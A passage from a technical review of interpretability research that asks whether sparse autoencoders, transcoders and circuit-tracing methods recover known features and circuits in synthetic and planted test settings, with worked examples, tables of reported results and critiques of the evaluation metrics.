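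| Reported edge | One-to-one matching, C = c1 | c1 and c2 merged into C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a→c1 | Correct (A→C) | Correct (A→C) |
| b→c2 | Wrong, c2 has no match | Correct (B→C) |
| c1→d | Correct (C→D) | Correct (C→D) |
| c2→d | Wrong, c2 has no match | Same edge as c1→d |
| a→d | Wrong | Wrong |

With one-to-one matching, two of the five reported edges are correct, and they cover two of the three planted edges. Merging c1 and c2 leaves four distinct edges, of which three are correct, and these cover the whole planted circuit. A researcher could also keep one-to-one matching but ignore every edge that touches an unmatched latent:

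| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-to-one, all edges count | 2/5 | 2/3 | 0.50 |
| One-to-one, edges of unmatched latents ignored | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| c1 and c2 merged | 3/4 | 3/3 | 0.86 |

All three rows score the same learned graph. Most of its edges are wrong under the first rule, but under the last the method found the whole circuit and added one false edge, so the conclusion depends on which row a paper reports. The edge a→d is the only clear mistake about connections, because it is wrong under every rule, and the other differences come from the split.

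Whether merging is fair depends on what C computes. Suppose A and B are independent and each is present on 10% of inputs, with latent c1 active exactly when A is present and latent c2 exactly when B is. If C means "A or B", it is present on 19% of inputs, and each latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of about 0.53 for C. Merging the two is reasonable in this case because together they cover every occurrence of C.

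If C means "A and B", it is present on only 1% of inputs, and c1 has a precision of 0.1. The reported edges are the same, so merging still gives 3/4 and 3/3, but the learned circuit is wrong because either input alone would switch on D. Latents should therefore be merged only if each has high precision for the feature and the group has high recall. Checking this requires more than the edge list.

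### Agreement under intervention

The learned circuit should also respond to changes as the planted one does. Interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the two outputs agree, can measure this too. Numerical outputs need a tolerance. InterpBench (Gupta et al.) counts a swap as having an effect if it changes the output by at least 0.05.

Matching also affects this score. Removing C from the learned circuit means setting both c1 and c2 to zero. If C means "A or B" and the researcher removes only c1, then D stays on whenever B is present, and the learned circuit seems to behave differently from the planted one. To test the false edge a→d, the researcher instead holds C fixed and changes A. This doesn't change D in the planted circuit.

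A good directional match doesn't guarantee that interventions work. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment by Bal (2026) that examined 22 features whose best-matching latent had a cosine similarity above 0.90. In a well-trained SAE, two of those latents never activated when their feature was present, so removing them could have no effect. In a deliberately degraded SAE, as many as 17 failed this way.

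Without a planted circuit, evaluations have to rely mainly on behaviour. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a language-model competition that scored circuits by how much of the model's behaviour they preserved, averaged over circuits of different sizes. This score doesn't use a list of true edges, so a circuit containing a→d could score as well as one without it. A second track scored learned variables by whether changing them had the expected effect.

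### Which features do dictionaries find?

Recent tests of SAEs on planted features mostly don't use a neural network. Researchers choose a direction for each feature, decide at random which features are active, and give the SAE only the sums of the active directions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, or about 21 per dimension, so the features overlap. The overlap is mild, with a feature's similarity to its nearest neighbour averaging about 0.15. Individual features are active on between 0.05% and 40% of inputs, and 34 are active at a time on average. The benchmark arranges 10,880 of the features in trees, where a feature such as "dog" can be active only if its parent "animal" is, and only one child of a parent can be active at once.

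Matryoshka SAEs recovered these features best, with an average F1 of about 0.88. They are trained to reconstruct the input from the first few latents alone and also from successively larger groups that include them, which encourages the early latents to represent general features. Logistic regression probes trained on the true labels averaged an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The two averages cover different sets of features, so they are only roughly comparable, but the probe results show that the activations contain enough information to detect common features reliably.

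Good reconstruction did not reliably indicate good feature recovery. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to best fit what remains of the input, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better, but their MCC and F1 fell. The SAEs seem to have used the overlaps between directions to build good approximations from the wrong features.

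Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. Higher interference made this test harder than SynthSAEBench. By the estimate √(k/d) used earlier for random directions, reading one feature directly picks up interference of about 0.45, compared with about 0.21 in SynthSAEBench. The test was easier in other ways, because the features were independent and the SAEs had exactly as many latents as features, with the correct average number active.

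They compared four types of SAE in two settings. In one, every feature was equally common, and in the other, a few features were common and most were rare:

| SAE type | How it limits activity | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, unequal frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | Keeps the k strongest latents on each input | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the strongest latents across a batch of inputs | 0.1% (3 features) | 7–9% |
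| JumpReLU | Uses a threshold for each latent | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Trains nested groups of latents | Almost none | 7–9% |

The three weaker types still explained about 67% of the variance in the first setting, and all four explained about 71% in the second. TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that the directions could be learned from these activations despite the overlap, although three common training methods didn't learn them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for each input leaves less room for other solutions.

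When features had unequal frequencies, the SAEs found almost only the most common ones. This makes sense for a loss based on squared error, because a feature active on one input in 100,000 contributes very little to the average error.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four types on SynthSAEBench, and TopK again did best. Matryoshka had the lowest average similarity, at 0.31 or 0.38 depending on how many latents were active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best in a comparison that included BatchTopK and JumpReLU but not TopK. The papers' different matching rules may explain part of the disagreement. Training also seems to have differed. TopK's average similarity reached 0.825, which 4,096 latents couldn't achieve across all 16,384 features, so Korznikov and colleagues either used wider SAEs or averaged over latents instead of features.

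### Why these failures are hard to see in a language model

Korznikov and colleagues then asked whether the usual evaluations would reveal such failures. They trained SAEs on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, along with versions that had part of the SAE restricted. One version kept the decoder directions fixed at their random starting values, and another kept the encoder fixed at its own. A third let the decoder directions change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

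The restricted versions scored close to ordinary SAEs on several tests. Their headline scores were 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a short description predicts a latent's activity, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept from one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact without changing others.

But no single restricted version achieved all of these scores. The SAE with a fixed random decoder scored 0.69 on detecting concepts but only 0.55 on changing facts. The version whose decoder could move a little scored 0.73 on changing facts and 0.66 on detecting concepts. All the restricted versions also reconstructed the activations less well than ordinary SAEs. Shi and colleagues mention that a fixed random decoder also did markedly worse than a trained one in a test on the GPT-2 small circuit that identifies a recipient. The results show that high scores on these tests are weak evidence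 that an SAE has found the correct directions, but they don't show that SAEs learn nothing.

Chanin found that two standard scores, which measure how removing selected latents changes what probes can detect, failed several reliability checks. Shi and colleagues report that a perfect dictionary, made of 4,096 true features with their exact values, scored lower on one of them than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Accuracy at detecting a concept from one latent had the opposite problem. It was above 0.99 even for SAEs whose matched cosine similarities ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

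### What missing features do to edges

Neither synthetic dataset contains a network that computes one feature from another, so neither can test edges directly. But a method can report a correct edge only if it has latents for the features at both ends. If an SAE found 8% of features, and each feature was equally likely to be found, it would have latents for both ends of only 0.6% of edges. If it found 43%, as TopK did, it would have them for 18%.

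The real figure depends on how common the features are. A circuit between common features could be recovered completely, while one between rare features could be missed altogether. A computed feature is often rarer than the features it is computed from. If A and B are independent and each is present on 1% of inputs, "A and B" is present on 0.01%. An SAE that favours common features would tend to find A and B but miss "A and B".

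Missing features can also create false edges. If the SAE in the example above found A, B and D perfectly but had no latent for C, a method that traces effects could report a→d and b→d. These influences are real, but they aren't direct connections in the planted circuit, so edge precision and recall would both be zero even though the SAE recovered three of the four features.

### How sparse feature circuits are built

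Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, developed the standard way to turn SAE latents into a circuit. They train SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream of every layer. The latents and the reconstruction errors become nodes, as in an attribution graph, so together they reproduce the original model exactly.

The next step is to choose a number m that summarises the behaviour, and pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. For subject–verb agreement, m can be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is", and a pair can be "The teacher" and "The teachers". The indirect effect of a node is the change in m when the node alone takes its value from the second input:

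IE = m(first input, with node a set to its value on the second) − m(first input)

Running the model once for every latent would take too long. Marks and colleagues therefore estimate the effect from a gradient, as

IE ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a on the second input − a on the first)

This requires only two forward passes and one backward pass for all nodes together. It underestimates effects in the earliest layers, so they use gradients at ten points between the two values in their experiments. They keep the nodes whose effect exceeds a threshold.

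Edges get a similar score. For an edge from u to a later node v, it is

(∂m/∂v) × (∂v/∂u) × (u on the second input − u on the first)

This estimates how much u changes m through v. When u and v are in the residual streams of neighbouring layers, Marks and colleagues subtract the part of this effect that passes through the attention or MLP nodes in between. They then apply a second threshold.

An edge in such a circuit therefore depends on m and on the chosen inputs. Suppose a planted circuit computes D = ReLU(A + B − 1), the AND of A and B, and m is D. If both features are absent on the first input and present on the second, changing either one alone leaves D at 0, so both have an indirect effect of 0 and the method drops them. If the researcher reverses the pair, changing either one alone lowers D from 1 to 0, and the method finds both. For an OR, the results are reversed. A fair test on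 a planted circuit would need pairs in both directions, and its recall should count only connections that the inputs exercise.

To evaluate a circuit, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value and measure

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit preserves all of the behaviour. Faithfulness is also measured for everything outside the circuit, where it should be close to 0 if the circuit is complete. The circuit interpreted for agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

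Error nodes make these scores harder to interpret. If an SAE has no latent for C, the information about C is in the error, and the graph may show a path from node a through an error node to node d. Such a circuit can be faithful without containing C as a feature. A researcher scoring it against a planted circuit should count C as missing.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies the method to a 26-layer model with 425,984 latents, but holds each error at its value on the first input. If C is missing from the latents and is the only route from A to D, a change in A then cannot reach D. With the same SAE, this version of the method would give no path from A to D, while the other would give one through an error node.

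### The perfect score on four Tracr tasks

Marks and colleagues used a language model, so they had no planted edges to check against. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, by O'Neill and Bui, reports a test on planted circuits. Its method scored a ROC AUC of 1.0 on four Tracr programs. ROC AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen component of the circuit above a randomly chosen component outside it, so guessing would give 0.5.

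O'Neill and Bui use an SAE to rank attention heads. Their method needs positive examples, where the circuit is active, and similar negative examples, where it isn't. They train the SAE on head outputs from just ten examples. For each head and example, they record only the most active latent, which they call a code. A head scores highly if many of its codes appear only on positive examples. The method produces a list of heads and doesn't test whether a latent matches a feature. A single code also couldn't represent several features that are active at once.

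On GPT-2 small, O'Neill and Bui make negative examples by changing the text, such as by replacing one of two names with a third so that the sentence no longer has a clear recipient. Their method identified attention heads with a ROC AUC between 0.82 and 0.95, measured against circuits that other researchers had found by hand.

This doesn't work for a compiled program, which runs the same computation on every input. O'Neill and Bui instead changed the model's internal vectors. Each attention head has weight matrices for queries, keys and values. If a matrix was all zeros, they added random noise to the corresponding vector on negative examples. Otherwise, they set the vector to zero.

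| Component | On positive examples | On negative examples | Codes found only on positive examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some nonzero weights | Varies with the input | Always zero | Usually several |
| All weights zero | Always zero | Random noise | At most one |

The answer key counts a component as part of the circuit if it writes a nonzero value to the residual stream, which is nearly the same as having nonzero weights. The researchers had to know which weights were zero to make the negative examples, so those examples already contain almost all of the answer. Counting how many different outputs each component produces on ordinary inputs should give much the same ranking without an SAE.

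O'Neill and Bui acknowledge that good performance was expected, since they corrupted the activations directly. They take the result as support for their explanation that the method finds heads that are active on positive examples and inactive on negative ones. This is reasonable, but the answer key covered queries, keys and values instead of features, and the uncompressed models had no superposition to resolve.

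Uncompressed Tracr models are also too easy a test to distinguish good methods from bad ones. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) reports a method that learns which neurons to keep, without using an SAE. On three of four compiled programs, it recovered every neuron in the circuit, which is finer detail than attention heads. The fourth program was only 42% accurate, and the method reproduced that accuracy too.

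The models that Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained on several tasks would allow a fairer version of O'Neill and Bui's test. Changing the token that selects the task would give negative examples without using the answer key, though the test would still be about attention heads.

As of late 2026, no published study seems to have tried an SAE circuit method on compressed Tracr models. Such a study would need few resources, but a failure might be hard to interpret. Compression can change the program, and Lindner and colleagues warn that some methods may depend on properties of real models that compiled ones lack. An SAE also needs many varied and sparse activations, and such small programs have only a few thousand inputs.

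### A known process without a planted circuit

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) tests SAEs on transformers trained from scratch on data from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. The process has four states and six symbols, and X knows the exact probability of moving from any state to any other.

The known truth here is the process that generated the data, not a circuit planted in the network, despite the test's name. The network's mechanism may differ from that process, since a transformer could predict the next symbol well without representing four separate states. The test also does not require superposition, because the network has 64 dimensions for four states.

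X sorts the network's activations into four clusters, uses the Hungarian algorithm to match clusters to states, and counts how often the network moves from one cluster to another. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true transition probabilities and the estimated ones, so lower is better. In the easy setting the symbols usually reveal the state, and in the hard setting they reveal little:

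| Source of the clusters | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Trained network, through an SAE | 0.117 | 0.258 | 0.416 |
| Untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |

The SAE didn't improve the score in any setting. In the medium setting, it lost about three quarters of the advantage the trained network had over the untrained one. X tried only one SAE, with 128 latents and two passes through its training data, so a better one might do less harm. An SAE also had little to separate, because there were so few states and so many dimensions.

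In the easy setting, the untrained network did almost as well as the trained one, because even random weights pass on information about recent symbols. Recovering the true process therefore isn't enough to show that the network learned it.

X's interventions give better evidence. At one position, X replaced an activation with the average for a chosen state and measured the divergence between the output and the correct symbol probabilities for that state. In the medium setting, the divergence fell from 0.385 to 0.188 with the correct average, but was 0.394 with the average for a wrong state. In the hard setting, the correct and wrong averages gave nearly the same divergence, 0.0223 and 0.0228. So the clusters had a specific effect on the output in the medium setting, but no detectable specific effect in the hard setting.

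## Does a transcoder learn the mechanism of the layer it replaces?

The synthetic tests of SAEs check whether latents match the features behind a vector of activations. Researchers expect more from a transcoder, because they read its latents and weights as an account of how the MLP computes its output from its input.

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) argues that the field underestimated this change. Olah thinks an awkward SAE makes the computation harder to follow but doesn't misstate it. This seems too generous, given the SAEs that reconstructed activations well from the wrong features. A transcoder can have readable latents and low error on ordinary data but still compute its outputs differently from the layer it replaces, and its method may fail on unusual inputs.

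Suppose an MLP reads feature A and writes feature C, and B always accompanies A in the training text. A transcoder latent that reads B and writes C makes no error on this text. The mistake shows only when an input contains A without B, or when a researcher removes one of the two. The usual checks would miss it. Dunefsky and colleagues, for example, tested faithfulness by measuring how much the model's next-token loss rose when a transcoder replaced the MLP.

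Olah notes that a transcoder can differ only so much from the mechanism of the layer it replaces, because it has a single nonlinear step and has to predict that layer's true output. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. Cross-layer transcoders loosen this limit, as the next section explains. But even a transcoder that replaces a single layer can still use a different mechanism.

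### The absolute-value test

Olah's planted layer computes the absolute value of each input separately, with two neurons per input:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Every input has its own coordinate and its own neurons, so this layer has no superposition. The two neurons for an input respond to opposite directions, but they are never active together. In the basic data, each xᵢ is active with a fixed probability and, when active, is uniform between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this layer with the tanh penalty learned almost exactly the planted neurons. With a plain penalty on total activity, it used its spare latents for duplicates.

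Olah then mixed one repeated input into the data:

p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

The true layer treats p like any other input, but the transcoder learned a latent for it. This latent adds

p × ReLU(s(p·x) − b)

to the output, where s and b are constants. It responds to p and outputs p, which is the correct answer because p has no negative entries.

The sparsity penalty favours memorising p. On p, a faithful transcoder needs three active latents, while the memorising one needs only one. Because tanh levels off, each strongly active latent adds about λ to the penalty. If p makes up a fraction r of the data, memorising it lowers the average penalty per input by about 2λr. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product controls whether such latents form, as this estimate suggests. A plain activity penalty also favours memorising. If every latent's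 output vector has length 1, the single latent needs an activity of √3, or about 1.73, while the three faithful latents need a total of 3.

To collect the full saving, the transcoder also has to silence the three ordinary latents on p. A hand-made example shows how, and what it costs. It uses ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) as the latent for p. It replaces ReLU(x₁) with ReLU(x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃), makes the same change for x₂ and x₃, and leaves the latents for negative inputs alone. For the first three coordinates:

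| Input | True output | Memorising output | Active latents, faithful | Active latents, memorising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (½, ½, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, −1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (½, 1, ½) | 1 | 3 |

The third input is p with x₃ switched off. In the true layer this changes only y₃, but in the memorising transcoder it also halves y₁ and y₂. The last row shows an error on an ordinary input with only one active coordinate. Because of errors like this, memorisation helps only if p is common enough.

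Olah's trained example behaved in much the same way. Here p made up 5% of the data, a share chosen to make memorisation marginal. The transcoder learned one latent for p and rotated the latents for x₁, x₂ and x₃ so that they did not activate on p. Olah identified the latents by comparing what each one added to the output, over many inputs, with what a list of candidate circuits would add. This matches latents by their effects, so it can catch errors that comparing output directions would miss.

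For the scan over settings, Olah used a simpler memorisation score. If c is the vector that a latent adds to the output on p, its score is

ReLU(c·p/√3 − max(c₁, c₂, c₃))

A faithful latent for x₁ adds (1, 0, 0) and scores 0, because 0.58 − 1 is negative. A latent that adds (1, 1, 1) scores 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. The transcoder's score is the sum over all its latents. Olah calls the measure crude. It also requires knowing p, and researchers don't have a list of the inputs that a transcoder trained on a language model may have memorised. Some memorising latents may also be correct, since language models probably memorise some text themselves.

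### Matching the slopes as well as the outputs

The memorising transcoder gives the right output at p but responds wrongly to small changes around it. The Jacobian records these responses. It is the matrix of slopes ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ, which give the change in each output per unit change in each input. At p, the slopes for the first three coordinates are:

| Output | True layer: x₁, x₂, x₃ | Hand-made transcoder: x₁, x₂, x₃ |
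| --- | --- | --- |
| y₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| y₂ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| y₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

The Jacobian of a layer of ReLU neurons is the sum of each active neuron's output vector times its input vector. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the Jacobian, and neither does doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights. Olah therefore regards the Jacobian, when examined across many inputs, as a natural standard form of the layer's weights.

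Jacobian matching adds a penalty for the difference between the two matrices:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖² = the sum of the squared differences between their entries

In the example, the penalty is 6. For a layer with 2,560 inputs and outputs, each matrix has about 6.6 million entries per token, so computing it in full would take a great deal of compute. Olah instead multiplies both matrices by a random vector v and compares the results, which takes little compute with the usual tools for computing gradients. If the entries of v are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ‖(J_MLP − J_TC)v‖² equals the full penalty. If the entries in the example are 1 or −1 at random, the result is 12 when all three signs agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise, so the average is 6. Training on slopes is established elsewhere as Sobolev training, and *DeepLight* (2026) uses it for a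 model of light passing through tissue.

In the 5% example, Jacobian matching removed the memorised latent, although the latents for x₁, x₂ and x₃ remained slightly rotated.

A transcoder could also satisfy the penalty without becoming faithful. It could add latents with large weights and very negative biases, so they are barely active on the relevant inputs. These latents add little to the output or to an activity penalty, but their large weights can correct the slopes. This is similar to gradient masking in work on adversarial attacks. Olah found that the tanh penalty helps considerably, because it is closer to a count of active latents. One could also penalise the size of each active latent's contribution to the Jacobian.

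Under superposition, a perfect match may be undesirable. Suppose one active feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other features. Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for the active feature and nine small ones for whatever else those neurons represent. A singular value measures how strongly a matrix passes on a change in one direction. A good transcoder should reproduce only the large one, because the small ones are a side effect of sharing neurons.

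The unwanted singular values are not always small. In the earlier network with six features and four neurons, the Jacobian has two nonzero singular values, about 1.15 and 1, when one feature is active. A transcoder with a single correct latent for that feature can match only one of them, so in a crowded network, strict Jacobian matching could push a transcoder away from the true features.

Olah calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to hold its claims with low confidence. One clear example is enough to show that transcoders can memorise inputs that the layer doesn't memorise. The remedy is less certain, because Olah tested it only on a layer without superposition.

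### Known neurons in a language model

A harder test needs units whose directions overlap. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active on each token, so its output is a sum of at most eight known vectors. The residual stream has 256 dimensions, so the neurons' 8,192 output vectors must overlap.

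The researchers trained a transcoder for one of these layers and an SAE on the layer's output, both with 8,192 latents, of which eight could be active. They scored the true output vectors by best matching:

| Method | Normalised squared error | Average similarity to the true output vectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |
| SAE | 0.038 | 0.465 |

By a rough estimate, random vectors would score about 0.24 under this lenient rule, so the transcoder's lead over the SAE is substantial. The lead held for other numbers of active latents and for two other ways of enforcing sparsity. The SAE had the easier task in one respect, because its input was also its target. The researchers think the transcoder did better because it had to reproduce the layer's responses to its inputs, which rules out some convenient but wrong decompositions.

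This is good evidence for preferring transcoders to SAEs, but it also shows that low error is weak evidence that a transcoder has learned the layer's mechanism. The transcoder had the same form as the layer and could have copied it exactly. It left only 1% of the output unexplained, yet its latents were on average well short of matching the true vectors. The test also doesn't cover shared neurons, because every known unit is a single neuron and a transcoder that copies the neurons is correct.

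### Latents that copy neurons

Transcoders for ordinary language models also copy neurons. *Sparse MLP Distillation*, a report on an internet forum, examined a transcoder with four times as many latents as the original MLP had neurons. It found that 29% of the latents, or about one per neuron, had nearly the same output direction as an original neuron. These copies accounted for most of the transcoder's performance and were about as hard to interpret as the neurons.

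In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such copies in 13 public transcoders. Neurons in recent models can output positive or negative values, so they treated each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They counted a latent as a copy of a unit if its input and output directions each had a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the unit's corresponding direction.

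At a threshold of 0.7, copies made up between 4% and 31% of the latents in the second half of each model. They were active far more often than other latents, so they supplied between 14% and 59% of all latent activations there, and more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders. These figures may be too low, because a rule that requires both directions to match would have missed nearly all the copies in *Sparse MLP Distillation*. Their input directions had an average similarity of only 0.15 to those of the neurons they copied, but in the one pair that report plots, the latent's activity had a correlation of 0.99 with the neuron's.

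A transcoder that copies neurons may be faithful to the layer, but it adds little to what the neurons already provide. It matters more whether the latents that don't copy neurons describe anything in the layer, and Shabalin and Piotrowski give two main reasons to doubt that they do.

One test measured the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's, treating each matrix as a list of numbers. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a language model from Google, the similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder. It was the same for the copies alone and about 0.05 for the other latents alone.

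This comparison favours latents that copy neurons, because an MLP's Jacobian is by definition a sum over its neurons. In the network with six features and four neurons, when one feature is active, a copy of either active neuron has a similarity of 0.68 to the network's Jacobian. The correct latent, which reads and writes only the active feature, has a similarity of 0.44. The low value of 0.05 still counts against the other latents, but the comparison can't establish that neurons are better units than features spread over several neurons.

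**Random seeds.** They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted the latents that appeared in both. With 32,000 latents and a fixed number active per token, about 9,800 appeared in both, and 7,600 of these were copies. With a million latents, only 22,000 appeared in both, and 10,500 of these were copies. Most of the extra latents therefore seem to depend on the starting weights, and many had hardly moved from them during training.

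However, the result depends on the type of transcoder. With JumpReLU and 262,000 latents, about 67,000 latents appeared in both runs, and at most 13,000 of those were copies. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they can't explain the rest. Ameisen and colleagues also used JumpReLU for circuit tracing, so the evidence from seeds is weakest for the type of transcoder that matters most for that method.

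An intervention gives a more mixed picture than the paper's summary suggests. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in one layer. In a transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents that write to the same part of the output, 63 with output directions close to a neuron's and 24 with a weaker match. They then subtracted the latents' contributions:

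| Latents removed | Accuracy at addition |
| --- | --- |
| None | 94.3% |
| 63 with a close match | 75.2% |
| 24 with a weaker match | No noticeable change |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

They conclude that the 24 latents are probably artefacts of incomplete training. But if those latents did nothing, removing all 87 should leave accuracy at about 75%. Accuracy drops much further, which suggests that the two groups can partly compensate for each other, like the backup components in planted transformers.

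### Distilling a layer into known and narrower students

Shabalin and Piotrowski also ran a simpler test in which they knew the units to look for. They trained new MLPs, the students, to reproduce the outputs of a teacher on ordinary text. The teacher was an MLP of the same type from Gemma 3 4B, with 10,240 neurons. The students were dense, with no sparsity penalty, so this tests learning by imitation rather than transcoders themselves. The widest student had enough neurons to copy the teacher exactly.

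The table shows how many teacher neurons had a match in each student at a threshold of 0.7. The third column gives this number as a share of the student's neurons, assuming one student neuron per match. The last column gives the ROC AUC for using a teacher neuron's average activation to predict whether it has a match.

| Neurons in the student | Teacher neurons with a match | Share of the student's neurons | AUC from average activity |
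| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,240 | 72.6% | 73% | 0.73 |
| 5,120 | 28.2% | 56% | 0.83 |
| 2,560 | 6.3% | 25% | 0.90 |
| 1,280 | 0.9% | 7% | 0.94 |

Even the widest student failed to match more than a quarter of the teacher's neurons, although it left only 2.3% of the output variance unexplained. So when a transcoder misses some neurons, the problem isn't necessarily specific to sparsity. Part of the difficulty seems to come from learning a layer from its outputs, because the squared error depends most on strongly active neurons.

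The narrowest student left only 15.2% of the variance unexplained but had almost no matches, so the narrow students didn't simply keep the strongest neurons and drop the others. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether students reproduce neurons that they haven't copied. For each teacher neuron, they split the tokens into those where it was among the 32 most active neurons and all the others. They defined separation as the distance between the layer's outputs on the two groups along the neuron's output direction, in standard deviations. They counted a neuron as represented if the student kept at least 70% of the teacher's separation.

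In the student with 2,560 neurons, about 9% of the teacher's neurons were represented and had a match under a more lenient threshold. Another 7% were represented but had no match. The researchers then predicted the activity of teacher neurons from all the student's neurons together. The median R² was 0.86 for neurons with a match, 0.62 for those represented without a match, and 0.53 for neurons of similar average activity in neither group. Because the last two values are close, the evidence for superposition in the student is suggestive at best.

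In one example, the student roughly matches the output of teacher neuron 4300 by combining neurons that respond to other features. Neuron 4300 responds to opening brackets in asides. The student has a neuron that responds to opening brackets before citations, but its contribution along neuron 4300's output direction has the wrong sign. Most of the correct signal comes from neurons for other punctuation and for digits. The largest contribution is from a neuron for dashes, which is most active on many of the same tokens as neuron 4300. Tracing the student's circuit would therefore give a misleading account of the teacher.

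Nobody planted the features that this layer represents, so the test can show only whether a student copied the teacher's neurons.

### What transcoders offer beyond neurons

In the same paper, transcoders reconstruct a layer's output better than its most active neurons do. On Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the strongest neurons gave a larger error than always guessing the average. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added a trained linear correction, the neurons preserved the model's final predictions better than transcoders did, but still reconstructed the layer less well. They infer that some of what transcoders capture doesn't matter to the model's behaviour. The comparison of predictions isn't quite even, though, because they trained the correction partly on those predictions and gave the transcoders no such training.

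Transcoders also have latents for rare and specific things. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and selected the latent or neuron that best detected each pair. They checked whether the text that most activated that latent or neuron contained the pair. For Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the selected latents and none of the neurons. The advantage depends on training, since the figure was 21.7% for a Matryoshka transcoder on another model and 2.6% for a plain one.

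In another example, Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in one layer are active, and each also responds to unrelated words, such as "transparent" or "teddy". One transcoder has latents that respond only to "red". A weighted sum of four neurons matched the output direction of one of these latents with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the closest single neuron. A correct latent should look like this if the layer represents "red" in superposition, but the researchers are unsure whether the model uses such a unit.

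A transcoder can have interpretable latents without having learned the layer's mechanism. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) found transcoder latents significantly more interpretable than the latents of SAEs trained on the same model and data. The memorised latent in Olah's test is easy to interpret because it responds to one recognisable input, yet it corresponds to nothing in the layer.

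A better test would use a layer whose neurons are known mixtures of sparser units. *Sparse Transformer* comes close by training a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate its sparse layer of 8,192. When a given sparse neuron was active, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the dense layer's average activity. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's associations. One dense neuron, for example, combined sparse neurons that respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon".

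The researchers trained their transcoder only on the sparse layer. A transcoder trained on this dense layer couldn't recover the sparse neurons just by copying the dense ones. Using the dense layer this way would first require checking which of the 8,192 sparse units it still computes, because the dense layer left 7.8% of the sparse layer's output unexplained and, like the students of the Gemma layer, may compute some outputs in its own way. Swapping one sparse unit's input pattern for another's and comparing the two layers' responses would show which units those are.

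## Do cross-layer transcoders keep the steps of a multi-step circuit?

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can leave out a step of a circuit, because one of its early latents can directly supply an answer that the original network computes several layers later. A transcoder that replaces only one layer can misstate a step but can't easily leave one out. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Georg Lange and colleagues tested whether a CLT would skip a step by planting a two-step circuit, and their CLT skipped the second one.

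### Repeated features and real steps

CLTs grew out of sparse crosscoders, a variant of SAEs and transcoders that Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They span layers because networks write the same feature at several layers. In many language models, the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and each layer divides its input by the input's size before reading it. If only one layer writes a feature, the feature fades, so later layers have to write it again to keep it readable.

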